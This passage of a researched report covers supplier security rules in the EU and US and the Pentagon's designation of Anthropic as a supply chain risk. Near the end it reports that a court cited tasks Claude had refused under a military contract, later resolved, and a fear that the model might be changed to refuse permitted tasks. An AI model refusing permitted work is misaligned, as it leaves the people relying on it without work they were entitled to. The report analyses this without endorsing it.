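### From promises to legal duties in Europe

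The EU's NIS2 directive makes some supplier security measures a legal requirement and gives inspectors the right to check them. Member states had until 17 October 2024 to write it into national law, but 19 of the 27 had not fully done so by May 2025, when the European Commission sent them formal warnings. National authorities can inspect "essential" organisations on site and order security audits. They can act against organisations in the lower "important" category only when they have some sign that the rules have been broken. The maximum fine for essential organisations must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

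In October 2024 the Commission added detailed rules that require cloud and data centre providers to have a supply chain security policy, put security terms into supplier contracts and keep a register of their direct suppliers. A European authority could therefore ask AWS or Microsoft for roughly the evidence outsiders would need to test the alliance's supplier promise, but it would not normally publish the answer.

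The Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital parts sold in the EU, from routers to software packages. It entered into force on 10 December 2024. Under the Act as adopted, from 11 September 2026 manufacturers must report flaws that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. They must meet the remaining requirements from 11 December 2027. Those include "due diligence" on components from other suppliers, including open source ones, and a bill of materials that lists at least the product's direct components. Manufacturers must show the list to authorities on request but don't have to publish it.

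The Act lets manufacturers of most products assess their own compliance. This self-declaration gives more assurance than a voluntary promise, because an authority can demand the evidence behind it and order the product off the market. The Act mostly excludes services that customers only use online, so it would largely not cover the hospital's chat assistant, though it would generally cover the drivers and firmware on the servers that run it.

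The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, whose signatories include five alliance members: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google and Microsoft. The code's security chapter applies only to the most capable models. A signatory must state which attackers its security should stop, including at least insiders and outsiders without state backing. Like RAND's levels for model weights, the chapter mainly covers theft and unauthorised access.

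A certificate could make this simpler for buyers. But TechRepublic's *EU's New Cybersecurity Act Could Ban High-Risk Suppliers* notes that the EU had adopted only one certification scheme in seven years, and that it covers products, not cloud services. Member states could not agree on a cloud scheme, partly because some wanted the highest grade to require protection from foreign laws.

### The end of the American self-declaration

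The United States has moved in the opposite direction. After SolarWinds, the Biden administration required companies selling software to federal agencies to declare that they followed certain secure development practices. MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements* dates this policy to September 2022 and the approval of a common form for these declarations to March 2024. Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026) reports that the administration also wanted to make the form part of the general rules for government purchases, but the next administration dropped that plan.

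On 23 January 2026 the White House budget office (OMB) cancelled the software attestation requirement. In its memo, quoted in Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026), the office criticises "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes" and complains that the old policy ignored insecure hardware. Each agency now decides whether to ask suppliers for the attestation form or a bill of materials. In *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026), Morrison Foerster expects this to create more uncertainty for suppliers.

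The complaint about hardware is fair, given the serious flaw in AMI's controller firmware. The claim that the declaration was burdensome is more doubtful. Lipner writes in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that his industry association, SAFECode, did not find it especially burdensome. Its main concern had been that the form covered too few of the practices in NIST's framework. This is fairly good evidence, because software companies had the most reason to complain about the paperwork. However, Lipner is describing organisations with mature security programmes, and a small supplier may have found the form harder.

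The criticism "unproven" is harder to dispute, because a signed form shows only that somebody was willing to sign it. But a company that signed a false form risked prosecution for deceiving the government, so its managers had a reason to check the form's accuracy before signing. If every agency now writes its own questions, suppliers may spend more time on questionnaires, and buyers will find it harder to compare the answers.

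### Judging suppliers by country or by conduct

All of these audits and declarations concern what a supplier does, but many governments also want to know which country it comes from. On 20 January 2026, the European Commission proposed a replacement for the EU's Cybersecurity Act. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Proposes Cybersecurity Act 2* describes the proposal as the EU's first general framework for the security of technology supply chains. It would apply to 18 critical sectors, according to the European Parliament, and would force mobile networks to depend less on high-risk suppliers.

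eucrim's *Commission Proposes Reform of the Cybersecurity Act* explains the mechanism. After a joint risk assessment, the Commission could designate a supplier as high-risk, limit the use of its equipment or have operators remove it by a set date. Milder measures include outside audits, staff vetting and a requirement to buy from more than one supplier. An operator that breached the rules could face a fine of up to 7% of its worldwide turnover, as Mondaq's *European Commission Announces New Cybersecurity Package* reports.

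The original text would also have let the EU designate whole countries as cyber security risks, but EU governments reportedly dropped that provision in late November. Kitson (2026) notes in *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China* that it could have applied to any country outside the EU, although most people took China to be the target. Chinese equipment makers such as Huawei could still face restrictions on critical infrastructure, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026). The European Parliament still has to agree to the law, so the final text could differ.

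The best argument for considering a supplier's country of origin is that an audit can't detect an order that a government hasn't given yet. A supplier might pass every inspection for years and then receive a secret instruction to send its customers a malicious update. Its engineers would sign the update with the right key, so it would pass every provenance check. China's 2017 intelligence law requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work, so a Chinese supplier might be unable to refuse. If operators wait for proof of misconduct, the equipment will already be in their networks when the proof arrives.

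The best argument for judging suppliers by their conduct is that their country of origin has been a poor guide to how attackers got in. SolarWinds, Salesloft and AMI are American companies. Microsoft is too, and Chinese state hackers read US government email by using a key it had neglected. A ban on Chinese components would have stopped none of these attacks. There is also no well-documented public case of a Chinese supplier sending Western customers a malicious update on government orders. That absence is weak evidence, since a state would probably save such an attack for a crisis, but the failures of trusted domestic suppliers are well established.

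Country rules also have drawbacks. The Greek business newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος (2026), in *ΕΕ*, reports that the Netherlands urged its partners to consider possible retaliation. Beijing had called the provision protectionism and threatened countermeasures. 刘 (2026), in *Chinese business community says proposed EU rules go beyond security needs*, reported for the state news agency Xinhua that a Chinese trade body argued the EU's proposals broke world trade rules and should judge technology by performance. The trade body speaks for companies that would lose sales, but the rules would also cost European buyers, because replacing working equipment uses money that could pay for other security measures.

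The alliance promises to apply the same commitments to suppliers of every nationality. This approach works well for careless suppliers but is poorly suited to a supplier under secret orders. The alliance's American members face a similar objection because of the US Cloud Act. A European government that distrusts Huawei because of Chinese law has some reason to ask what American law could make Microsoft do, even if it considers the American courts a much better safeguard.

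The governments' compromise is arguably more sensible than either pure position. Regulators would assess particular companies and sectors but could still consider "non-technical risks" from countries outside the EU. A 2018 US law similarly bars federal agencies from buying certain equipment from five named Chinese companies. Country of origin should probably matter most for components that the maker can update remotely and the customer can't inspect, such as accelerator firmware. It should matter much less for an open source package that anyone can read and that the buyer has pinned to one version.

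### Anthropic as a supply chain risk

Two weeks after Anthropic signed the alliance's principles, the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. The dispute was about the terms on which Anthropic sold its Claude models. The Pentagon did not accuse it of installing malware or leaking data.

Mondaq's *Developments In Anthropic Challenges To Department Of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* traces the dispute to negotiations over a military AI platform. The department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed, except for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous lethal weapons. On 27 February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the designation. Hegseth also said military contractors could no longer do any business with the company, though Anthropic was to keep serving the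 department for up to six months.

The department relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. Section 3252 of the defence code covers what "an adversary" might do to a system, while section 4713, part of a 2018 law on federal purchasing, covers what "any person" might do. The broader wording gave the government more discretion under the purchasing law.

Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled largely for Anthropic on 27 August. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she wrote of the government's evidence that "the record is slim" and found that the supply chain designation under Section 3252 was retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. The government had previously reserved this designation for foreign adversaries. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain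 Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, the company won four of its five claims, and the court concluded that the department's risk assessment misunderstood how the technology works.

The appeals court in Washington, D.C., reached the opposite result under Section 4713 on 25 September, by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would change Claude to refuse tasks the contract allowed.

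The evidence for that fear was mixed. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude after deployment. The court considered it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. The court also cited tasks the model had refused, although Anthropic had later resolved those problems.

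Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank founded by former Trump officials, defends the Pentagon's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He argues that a military can't plan around a vital AI system if the vendor keeps control over its lawful uses. The concern is real, because a military that discovered such a limit during an operation would be in serious trouble. But Anthropic had stated its two exceptions in advance, so the department could have bought from another vendor without designating anyone. The designation went further and stopped contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

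If applied widely, the appeals court's reasoning could cover many suppliers, because almost every AI developer trains its model to refuse some requests and most can update it. A buyer would then learn little from the term "supply chain risk" about whether anyone had tampered with the product. The term might mean only that the supplier and a government disagreed about how to use the product.

The case is still pending. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because since 2018 the full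 court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive, though three cases are a small basis for a forecast.

For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems, though the ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. If the hospital's vendor also used Claude for a Pentagon contract, it would have to replace the model there, test the new one and adjust its prompts. Running two models might then cost more than switching the hospital as well. The hospital's patients could get a different assistant because of a dispute over weapons and surveillance, and the hospital could not have learned of that risk from any of the security certificates in the chain.
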